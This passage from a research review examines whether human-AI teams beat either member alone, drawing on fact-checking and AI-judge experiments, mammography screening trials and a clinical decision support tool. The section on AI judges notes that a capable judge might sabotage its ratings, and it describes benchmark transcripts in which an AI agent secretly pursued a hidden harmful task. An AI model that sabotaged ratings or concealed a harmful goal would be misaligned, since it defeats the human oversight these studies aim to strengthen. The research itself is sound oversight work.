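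The 2026 update found larger gains over humans alone when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and the analysis did not correct for testing many factors. They report no similar increase when the team is compared with the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

One would expect that pattern if explanations mainly make people accept the AI's answers more often. When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its answers raises the person's score towards the AI's but not beyond it. Campagner and colleagues cite several papers warning that explanations can increase automation bias because they are persuasive. They suggest using explanations to show how reliable the AI is on the case at hand, or to offer an alternative hypothesis. *The effect of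 medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with GPT-4 and published image-based cases, attributes differences in physicians' performance to the format of the explanation.

In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, human-AI teams were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, even when the AI gave only its recommendation and confidence score, without an explanation.

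Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output protects against simple copying, because it gives them their own opinion to compare with the AI's. But it isn't enough to produce complementarity. All seven clinical datasets used this procedure, and four of the teams still did worse than the AI. The procedure might even encourage anchoring, since people may defend an answer they have committed to, but none of the seven analyses compares it with showing the AI's answer first. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 of their radiologists diagnose 50 patients alone and then again with the AI, while others saw the AI's estimates from the start for some patients. They found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnosis.

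Another proposal is to slow people down, for instance by prompting them to reconsider when they are about to overrule the AI. Campagner and colleagues recommend this kind of friction but don't measure its effect. Their knee MRI counts show how selective it would have to be. The radiologists needed 47 more right answers to beat the AI. If a prompt had made them abandon overrides at random, even abandoning all 440 would have gained only 36. If 70% of the overrides they abandoned had been mistakes, abandoning 120 would have gained 48, just enough to beat the AI. People therefore need some way to tell which of their overrides are mistakes, as well as a prompt to hesitate.

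Ordinary training and motivation haven't taught radiologists how much an AI's evidence overlaps with their own. Agarwal and colleagues told their participants how the AI worked and how accurate it was, and showed them 50 example cases with its output. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before, and only 16% considered this one inaccurate. Some were also offered a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. The example cases may have been a poor way to learn about the overlap. To see it, a radiologist would need a joint record of past cases.

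Dividing the work between the person and the AI has somewhat better support. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance. Their teams beat the better member by a g of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, teams with some division of labour performed significantly better relative to their better member than teams without it, although this finding is also exploratory. Campagner and colleagues also propose an AI system that withholds its answer when it is likely to be wrong. This would work in a similar way, because the AI would not influence the person's judgement in the cases where the team most needs it, provided the system can identify those cases.

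## Experiments in which people and models judge AI output

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge the output of other models, because people are slow and often less accurate. If the judge shares a mistake with the model it is judging, nobody catches it, and during training the judge may reward it. An AI judge is likely to share some mistakes, since models often fail on the same questions. A person may not share those mistakes, even if they make more overall.

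Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, give further reasons for keeping people involved. A capable enough AI judge might sabotage its ratings, and we have far more experience of guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest models. They also argue that people are right by definition about what people want, though this holds only for the person whose wishes are at stake. In one task used by Shi and colleagues, hired raters had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They matched the user's choice in 46% of test cases, and Anthropic's Sonnet did so in 53%. Both rates are close to chance, although the questions left out earlier parts of the conversation.

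Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a person adds anything to an AI judge. Rishub Jain led or co-led the three main studies, so they form a single research programme and are not independent replications.

### Checking facts in a chatbot's answers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters decided whether each sentence was accurate, and trained fact-checkers supplied the answer key. The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

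The AI judge was right 87.7% of the time. Individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. Using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and the majority vote otherwise, raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The whole gain came from the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the majority vote on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. People's accuracy also fell on these sentences, but much less than the AI's. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain is probably a little overstated, but the combined method was also more accurate than the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

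They then tested whether the AI's help could make people more accurate on those 280 sentences. This looked unpromising because the AI was less accurate than the raters on them. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth worked without it. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The 45% figure is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row.

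| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it whether it was right or wrong, so they gained little overall. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy across the 280 sentences. It may have done no harm because a quotation can be sound even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

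Another group saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This neither helped nor harmed them, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. Even raters who could double their hourly pay by being accurate followed the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw its reasoning.

Routing the 280 sentences to people who had the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because the researchers had reopened the experiment to people who had already taken part. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided individual accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and routing sentences to unaided people brought accuracy to 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people significantly less accurate.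 Assistance that helps beginners may therefore be useless or harmful to them a few weeks later.

### A smaller gain on a wider set of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether the result extends beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, reasoning, long documents, factual search and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and 420 crowd workers together gave each question at least three answers. The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the model answered 98.3% of its questions correctly.

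On the 952 test questions, the model scored 68.9% and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rules scored 69.3%, about four more right answers than the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have added 8.9 points to the model's score. The study was also too small to distinguish the rules' gain from no gain. The researchers had planned its size around the larger effect in the fact-checking study, and they estimate that it had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points.

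The results differ partly because the AI's low confidence meant different things in the two studies. In the fact-checking study, people were 11 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure. Xu and colleagues examined the 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model scored 37.7% on them, and the majority answer from unaided people scored 35.2%. These questions were hard for both, so handing them all to people would have lowered accuracy.

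Other raters answered the same 122 questions after seeing the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own score. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a rise that was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from questions the model had already answered correctly. The accuracy of the majority vote improved much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

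Unaided raters in this study may not have been fully independent of AI, because their instructions allowed them to look things up with AI tools as long as they didn't rely on those tools alone.

The researchers also tried having the model split each question into smaller ones and ask people mainly about those it was unsure of. This helped with long documents and factual searches. But of the 122 questions, 17 were about deception transcripts, and the method answered none of these correctly, while the unaided majority answered nine correctly. The model had split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. For example, when an assistant and a user discussed gardening, the smaller questions were about gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

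The answer key for deception may mislabel some transcripts. In one set of 106 transcripts, an AI agent had a hidden harmful task alongside its ordinary one. The key counts a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed the hidden task, so a rater who correctly noticed a failed attempt would lose a point. Shi and colleagues, who also used 106 transcripts from this source, found such a case when they read their data.

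### Safety tasks and lost corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, is the largest and most recent of the three studies. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and others whether an AI system's message was deceptive. The rest covered facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning, bias and users' preferences. Three people answered each question unaided, three others answered it with one kind of AI help, and another three answered it with a second kind.

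As described earlier, Sonnet scored 65.3%, slightly more than the unaided committees, and errors were less correlated between people and models (0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60). If an oracle chose the correct answer whenever either judge gave it, Sonnet and Gemini together would score 74.9% on the 3,163 test questions. Sonnet and the human committees would score 79.1%, although the committees were no more accurate than Gemini. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight question sets. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a person can catch mistakes that a second AI judge would miss.

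The size of the opportunity generalizes less well. The researchers wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they kept only question sets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected others on which models scored about 96%, where the opportunity could be at most about 4%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also not the strongest models available.

One kind of help was a list of up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a reason for each but no confidence scores. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table compares committees with and without this help. The researchers report overall accuracy, accuracy on the model's errors, and the unaided ceilings; the other figures are derived from these.

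| | Unaided, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's candidates | Unaided, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | 72% | 76.6% | 71% |

Gemini's help made people two points more accurate but lowered the ceiling by about five points. If a study reported only human accuracy, this help would look like a success, even though the committees now corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The same happened to clinicians in six of the seven medical datasets described earlier.

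On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, committees were right 89.7% of the time unaided, 81.2% with candidates from Sonnet and 84.9% with smaller questions from Gemini. The help made them more accurate on safe plans, but this is a bad trade-off for a safety check, since approving a dangerous plan usually does more harm than refusing a harmless one.

Showing several candidates was meant to help people notice when the model's top answer was wrong, but it rarely did. In two of the question sets, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% and 16% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one. Gemini's method also left people less to do than its design suggests. It had already filled in 96% of the answers to the cultural questions, so raters mostly reviewed the model's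 work.

These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The models that helped raters also had no web search, while the models in the comparison could search on the factual and cultural questions. Human accuracy on the factual questions was 26 points lower with Sonnet's candidates, and some of that drop may reflect poor advice from a model without search. But accuracy fell where the model was wrong and rose where it was right, which weaker raters alone would not explain.

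Shi and colleagues also had to correct two faults in the comparison. In an early version of the data, the unaided committees had about seven answers per factual question, while the assisted ones had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the unaided condition looked better than it was. On the cultural questions, the software had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers that people gave with Gemini's help. Shi and colleagues have not released the human ratings, so others can't fully check the corrected results.

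### Why better calibration may not help a router

A router that could pick out the right answers from the unaided ones would still have gained more than ten points. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, rescaling method, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they reported whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which biases the results in the routers' favor. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human committee and the model.

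That standard is demanding, because someone using the system wouldn't know in advance which member would do better on each question set. But the simple rule of following whichever member gave more consistent answers raised accuracy on all the test questions from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%, a small but statistically significant gain. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%.

For a router, it matters more that confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones than that they are well calibrated. A common measure of this separation is AUROC, which the face-matching studies also used. Here it is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement within the human committees.

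Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in half its answers and 85% in the other half, but is right on only 70% of the first half and 60% of the second. Recalibration replaces 95% with 70% and 85% with 60%. The order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays at about 0.55. A router that referred every answer below 90% will refer the same ones with a threshold of 65%. Recalibration can help a rule that compares the model's confidence with a person's, because it puts the two on the same scale, but it can't show which of the answers scored 70% are wrong.

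On the deception tasks used by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, and none of the 39 raw and recalibrated measures they tried did noticeably better. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so rescaling its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Scores can also be calibrated across several tasks together but not on any one of them. If a model gives every answer 70% confidence, and gets 90% of answers right on one task and 50% on another of the same size, its scores are calibrated overall but off by 20 points on each task. Shi and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which the average gap between confidence and accuracy after rescaling was 4 to 9 points across all tasks together but 14 to 18 points within individual tasks.

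Even a score that identified the model's likely errors wouldn't show whether a person would do better, which is the problem that learning to defer tries to solve. One comparison used only questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and either Sonnet or the human committee was right, but not both. On cultural questions, the committee was right 33 times and Sonnet 17. On reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right 17 times and the committee 11.

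The routers did worst on the three question sets about unsafe actions and deception, where a human check would matter most. In those sets, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by all three routing methods that the researchers compared, versus 3% to 4% in the other five sets. In 39 cases, the committee correctly judged that a robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The human answers were just as consistent, and the router followed Sonnet because its rule settled ties in favour of the AI.

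A router could instead use the content of the question. Xu and colleagues noticed that people did well on facts they could find with one search and on signs of social manipulation, while the model did better on questions that combined several facts and on technical sabotage. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions for a language model that chose who should answer. This router scored about one point lower than the AI alone, averaged over the eight question sets, but the difference could be due to chance. Routers that used the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did better than the better member of the team on some question sets, but not consistently.

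Shi and colleagues suggest giving raters evidence without a verdict, as in the fact-checking study, or asking for their judgement before they see any advice. They recommend testing both methods on wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence, because a router that relies on the model's confidence may never send those answers to a person.

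## Clinical trials and screening programmes

Most of the experiments described so far used stored cases, where a wrong answer harmed nobody. Studies of real patients can show whether a human-AI team finds more disease or leaves people healthier. But few include a group for whom the AI decides alone, so most can show augmentation or safety, but not complementarity.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence of benefit from AI that flags findings in images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested the AI in randomised trials in both. Breast screening is especially informative because it already had a procedure for settling disagreements between two readers.

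### How AI enters double reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In Germany, they read it independently. If either suspects cancer, the case goes to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a head radiologist decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme in which double reading detected only 70% to 72% of cancers.

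Screening programmes have tried three main ways of adding AI. They differ in what happens when the AI and a radiologist disagree:

| Arrangement | The AI suspects cancer, the radiologist doesn't | The radiologist suspects cancer, the AI doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one reader | The case goes to a consensus meeting | The case goes to a consensus meeting |
| AI sorts cases by risk | A second radiologist also reads the case, but the radiologists can dismiss the AI's suspicion | The radiologist can recall the woman or ask for a consensus meeting |
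| AI acts as a safety net | An alert asks the radiologist to look again, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it | The case goes to a consensus conference |

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, tested the first arrangement. Two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram, so the researchers could compare several possible teams on the same women. The radiologists couldn't see the AI's result until the consensus meeting. One radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

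Unusually, ScreenTrustCAD also evaluated the AI without a radiologist as first reader. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that the AI alone was on a par with double reading. However, radiologists still reviewed the AI's flags at a consensus meeting. Both results are comparisons with two radiologists, so they do not show how much the one radiologist added to the AI.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested the second arrangement, in which AI sorts cases by risk. It was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden at random to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Sixteen radiologists read the images, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

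The AI system, Transpara 1.7, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each that scored 10. The system marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were told to turn these marks on only after reading the images unaided, and to recall any woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

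The radiologists saw the risk score from the start, so their readings were less independent of the AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they intended to use the resulting bias. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms at low scores, where they know cancer is rare, and dismiss fewer real findings at high scores, where they know it is common. The scores separated the women well. In the trial's first safety analysis, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations with a score of 10, but only one for about every 5,000 with scores from 1 to 7.

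The first eight rows of the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The last three come from the final report and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
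| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| – invasive | 270 | 217 |
| – in situ (not yet invasive) | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The radiologists kept false alarms down partly by overruling the AI. They recalled only 39% of the 655 women whose AI scores were in the top 1%. If they had recalled them all, about 400 more women would have had further tests.

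Interval cancers are cancers found between a clear screening result and the next round. They were the trial's main outcome and are the closest measure of how many cancers screening misses. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, set out to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University overstated the result by announcing it as "Fewer missed cancer cases".

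The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI-supported group had 420 known cancers and the other group 355. Some of the 65 extra may be due to chance. The rest are probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next round or later, or never. Each of these raises measured sensitivity, because it counts as found but would not have counted as missed if screening had not detected it. If all 65 were of this kind, sensitivity for cancers that would appear within the follow-up period would be about 77% with AI, compared with 74% without it.

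Finding a cancer early helps the patient only if it would have become dangerous. The evidence on whether AI-supported screening finds more of these cancers is mixed. It found 12 more in situ cancers of the highest grade and no more of the lowest, as well as 21 more invasive cancers of the more aggressive molecular subtypes. But the largest increase in invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Results from the next screening round would show whether the extra detections lead to fewer cancers later.

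### Would the AI have done as well alone?

MASAI had no AI-only group. It shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists, at least in finding cancers at screening, but not that they do better than the AI. The first safety analysis permits a rough comparison, because Lång and colleagues listed the AI's scores for the 39,996 women who had AI-supported screening by that point:

| Which women get recalled | Women recalled | Known cancers among them |
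|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of AI scores | 490 | 136 |
| All with an AI score of 10 | 2,875 | 208 |
| Those the radiologists chose, with AI support | 861 | 244 |

If the AI had recalled the 861 women with the highest scores, it would have found between 136 and 208 of the 244 cancers the radiologists found. To match their total, it would have had to find at least 36 more cancers among the women they had cleared.

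That seems unlikely from interval cancers alone. The full trial had 82 of them, which implies about 62 among these women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a retrospective study, found that this version of the AI gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10, which would be about 28 of the 62. But further tests on the women the AI chose might have uncovered slow-growing cancers that caused no symptoms within two years, and nobody knows how many of those there were. The figures suggest, but don't prove, that the radiologists added something to the AI.

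The trial took place at one Swedish centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Sweden also recalls few women by international standards. A programme that recalls more women may gain less from the extra cases the AI flags and more from its help in clearing normal ones.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

PRAIM tested the third arrangement, the safety net, on 461,818 women at twelve screening sites in Germany. It used a system from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. The study applied the decision referral approach simulated earlier on German data, with the AI advising radiologists instead of making the decisions.

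In PRAIM, the software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal before the radiologist opened them. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it above a separate, much higher threshold for suspicion, an alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist accepted or rejected the alert. Unlike the radiologists in MASAI, those in PRAIM gave their own answer before seeing that the AI suspected cancer, although they knew from the start which examinations it considered normal.

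PRAIM was an observational study in which each radiologist chose, for every examination, whether to use the ordinary viewer or one that displayed the AI's output. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. In 59% of these examinations, only one reader did.

This freedom caused a serious problem, because the more suspicious examinations tended to end up in the control group. The worklist showed the normal tags, so some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to the ordinary one for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as that the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once.

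Eisemann and colleagues abandoned their original analysis and reweighted the data. Their method gives most weight to examinations that could almost equally well have ended up in either group, judging by who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The adjustment made a large difference:

| | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
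| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were slightly lower. Before adjustment, the gain in detection was less than half as large, and the AI group had clearly more recalls. An adjustment is necessary, and the researchers tested theirs in several ways. In one test, they looked for an effect where there should have been none and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test can't rule out a bias that accounts for a good part of the gain. MASAI is the better evidence that AI raises detection. The PRAIM results suggest that something similar probably happens with 119 radiologists, five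 makes of machine and no strict protocol.

PRAIM's most useful data on complementarity show how often radiologists and the AI corrected each other. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on examinations they had called normal. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, just under half, and 204 of the women recalled as a result had cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and found 20 cancers among them.

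Every woman had a second reader, who might have spotted some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far in writing that these would otherwise have been missed. Even so, the AI's corrections of the radiologists were far more productive than the reverse. The researchers estimate that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

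Radiologists might have been able to find more than 20 cancers among those examinations. In the control group, where neither reader submitted a report through the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI considered normal, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. The normal tag could produce such a gap by making radiologists less watchful, and they did read tagged examinations quickly, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those with neither a tag nor an alert. But radiologists recalled about the same share of these women in both groups. The gap is worth investigating, but with only 45 cancers in total and no random assignment, it is not evidence of automation bias.

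### Older computer-aided detection

Radiologists had computer aids long before these systems. Conventional computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious areas, like the tool in the breast-screening model described earlier. Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues, which found that detection of in situ cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics introduced CAD. That increase was not statistically significant, and there was no matching rise in invasive cancers. CAD also raised the number of false alarms and their associated costs, and its use in screening could not be justified.

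The newer results differ most clearly in false alarms. MASAI found 76 more cancers with seven more false alarms, and PRAIM's adjusted recall rate didn't rise. Better software probably explains part of this, as Lång and colleagues suggest, but the designs also changed how often the software interrupts radiologists. The MASAI researchers worried that too many marks would disturb the radiologists or increase false alarms, so they limited marks to about 30% of examinations. In PRAIM, alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of the AI group's examinations, and one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, which is often enough to give radiologists reason to take the next alert seriously.

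Besides marking images, the AI in MASAI sent roughly the riskiest tenth of cases to two radiologists and the rest to one. This concentrated human attention where cancers were most likely, which could benefit the programme even if the marks did not change any radiologist's judgement.

However, many of the extra cancers found with AI are still in situ. In PRAIM, screening with AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were in situ. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −4.3% to 21.3%. In MASAI, a larger share of the extra cancers was invasive (53 of 76). Lång and colleagues warn that AI may still be oversensitive to calcifications, small deposits that typically signal in situ cancer. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the patient, so a human-AI team can find more of them without improving anyone's health.

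### Language-model assistants in clinics

Besides images, a language model can check the history a clinician takes, the tests they order and the drugs they prescribe. The largest studies of this come from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review their notes during the visit.

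Penda's first version of the tool gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. The second version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes, and gives a green, yellow or red response. Green means no concerns. Clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow response, but they must read and acknowledge a red one before they continue. They can still reject its advice.

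The timing of the check mattered. Penda had considered running it when the patient left the consulting room for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it was awkward. Penda also had to raise the threshold for red alerts about incomplete medical histories, because early versions produced so many that clinicians might have ignored them all.

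*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That amounts to one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

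Penda and OpenAI staff ran this study, and the reviewers judged only the clinicians' notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to record a missing detail will improve the notes even if the patient's treatment stays the same. Reviews by language models showed larger improvements than the physicians' reviews did, with GPT-4.1's, for instance, showing 22% fewer treatment errors. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o come from the same company, and a gap of this kind would be expected from the earlier finding that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, though it has other possible explanations.

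A randomised trial followed in the same clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and recorded whether their patients' treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial didn't show that patients did better with AI. Treatment failed so rarely, though, that the trial could easily have missed a benefit of a few patients per 1,000.

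Clinicians' notes improved again in the trial, with experts more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI support. But the researchers found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, avoided needless malaria drugs, or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. These results fit the suspicion that the tool changed the records more than the care patients received.

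The trial also shows how clinicians responded when the AI disagreed with them. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decision unjustified in 716 cases.

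Following bad advice can explain few of the unjustified decisions. The panel rated the advice neutral or worse in at most 82 alerts, so at least 634 of these decisions were responses to acceptable advice. The clinicians' main fault was anchoring, as it had been in the four clinical datasets where the team failed to beat the AI. Making people acknowledge an alert evidently doesn't make them act on it. However, the panel judged from records, which may have omitted a clinician's reasons, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

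When clinicians respond to an alert, it can change what happens to a patient. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits with an initial red response fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. They think this shows that clinicians improved their own practice, but it could also mean that clinicians learned what to write to avoid an alert.

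None of these studies had an AI-only group, and one would be hard to arrange, because GPT-4o received only what the clinician had observed and typed. If the clinician missed a rash, the model couldn't correct the mistake. GPT-4o is several generations old, but a newer model would depend on the same notes.

### Verification bias

To count a team's errors, researchers need to know which patients were ill, and they usually learn this only for patients whom somebody investigated. If either the doctor or the AI system flags a patient, further tests will often show whether the patient is ill, but nobody tests a patient whom both judge healthy. The resulting verification bias hides illnesses that both missed, which are the errors a human-AI team is meant to prevent.

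Suppose that 100 women in a screening programme have cancer. The numbers are invented. A radiologist and an AI system both spot 60 of the cancers, the radiologist alone spots 12, the AI alone spots 15, and both miss 13. What a study finds depends on which women have further tests:

| Cancers that come to light | Number | Radiologist's sensitivity | AI's sensitivity | Missed by both | Error correlation φ |
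|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the radiologist flagged | 72 | 100% | 83% | 0 | Undefined |
| Those that either flagged | 87 | 83% | 86% | 0 | −0.18 |
| All | 100 | 72% | 75% | 13 | 0.31 |

The first row resembles many retrospective studies, which run an AI system on old mammograms. Nobody biopsied the women whom the radiologists had cleared, so when the AI correctly flags one of them, the result may count as a false alarm. The second row resembles a prospective study that follows up every disagreement. Such a study compares the radiologist and the AI more fairly but makes them look better as a team than they are. Their errors seem negatively correlated, when in fact they tend to miss the same cancers.

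Later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that screening missed. MASAI followed women for two years and used interval cancers to count misses by both the radiologists and the AI, although this count leaves out cancers that caused no symptoms in that time. PRAIM's published results required only 200 days of follow-up after screening, so they can't provide such a count. They also don't show what happened after 1,156 alerts were rejected, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that each rejection could have been a sensible decision or a missed cancer.

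Interval cancers also show that no combination of two readers can catch every cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women who later developed interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), they saw no abnormality even with hindsight. Some of those cancers may have left traces that only an AI system could detect, and others may not have existed yet.

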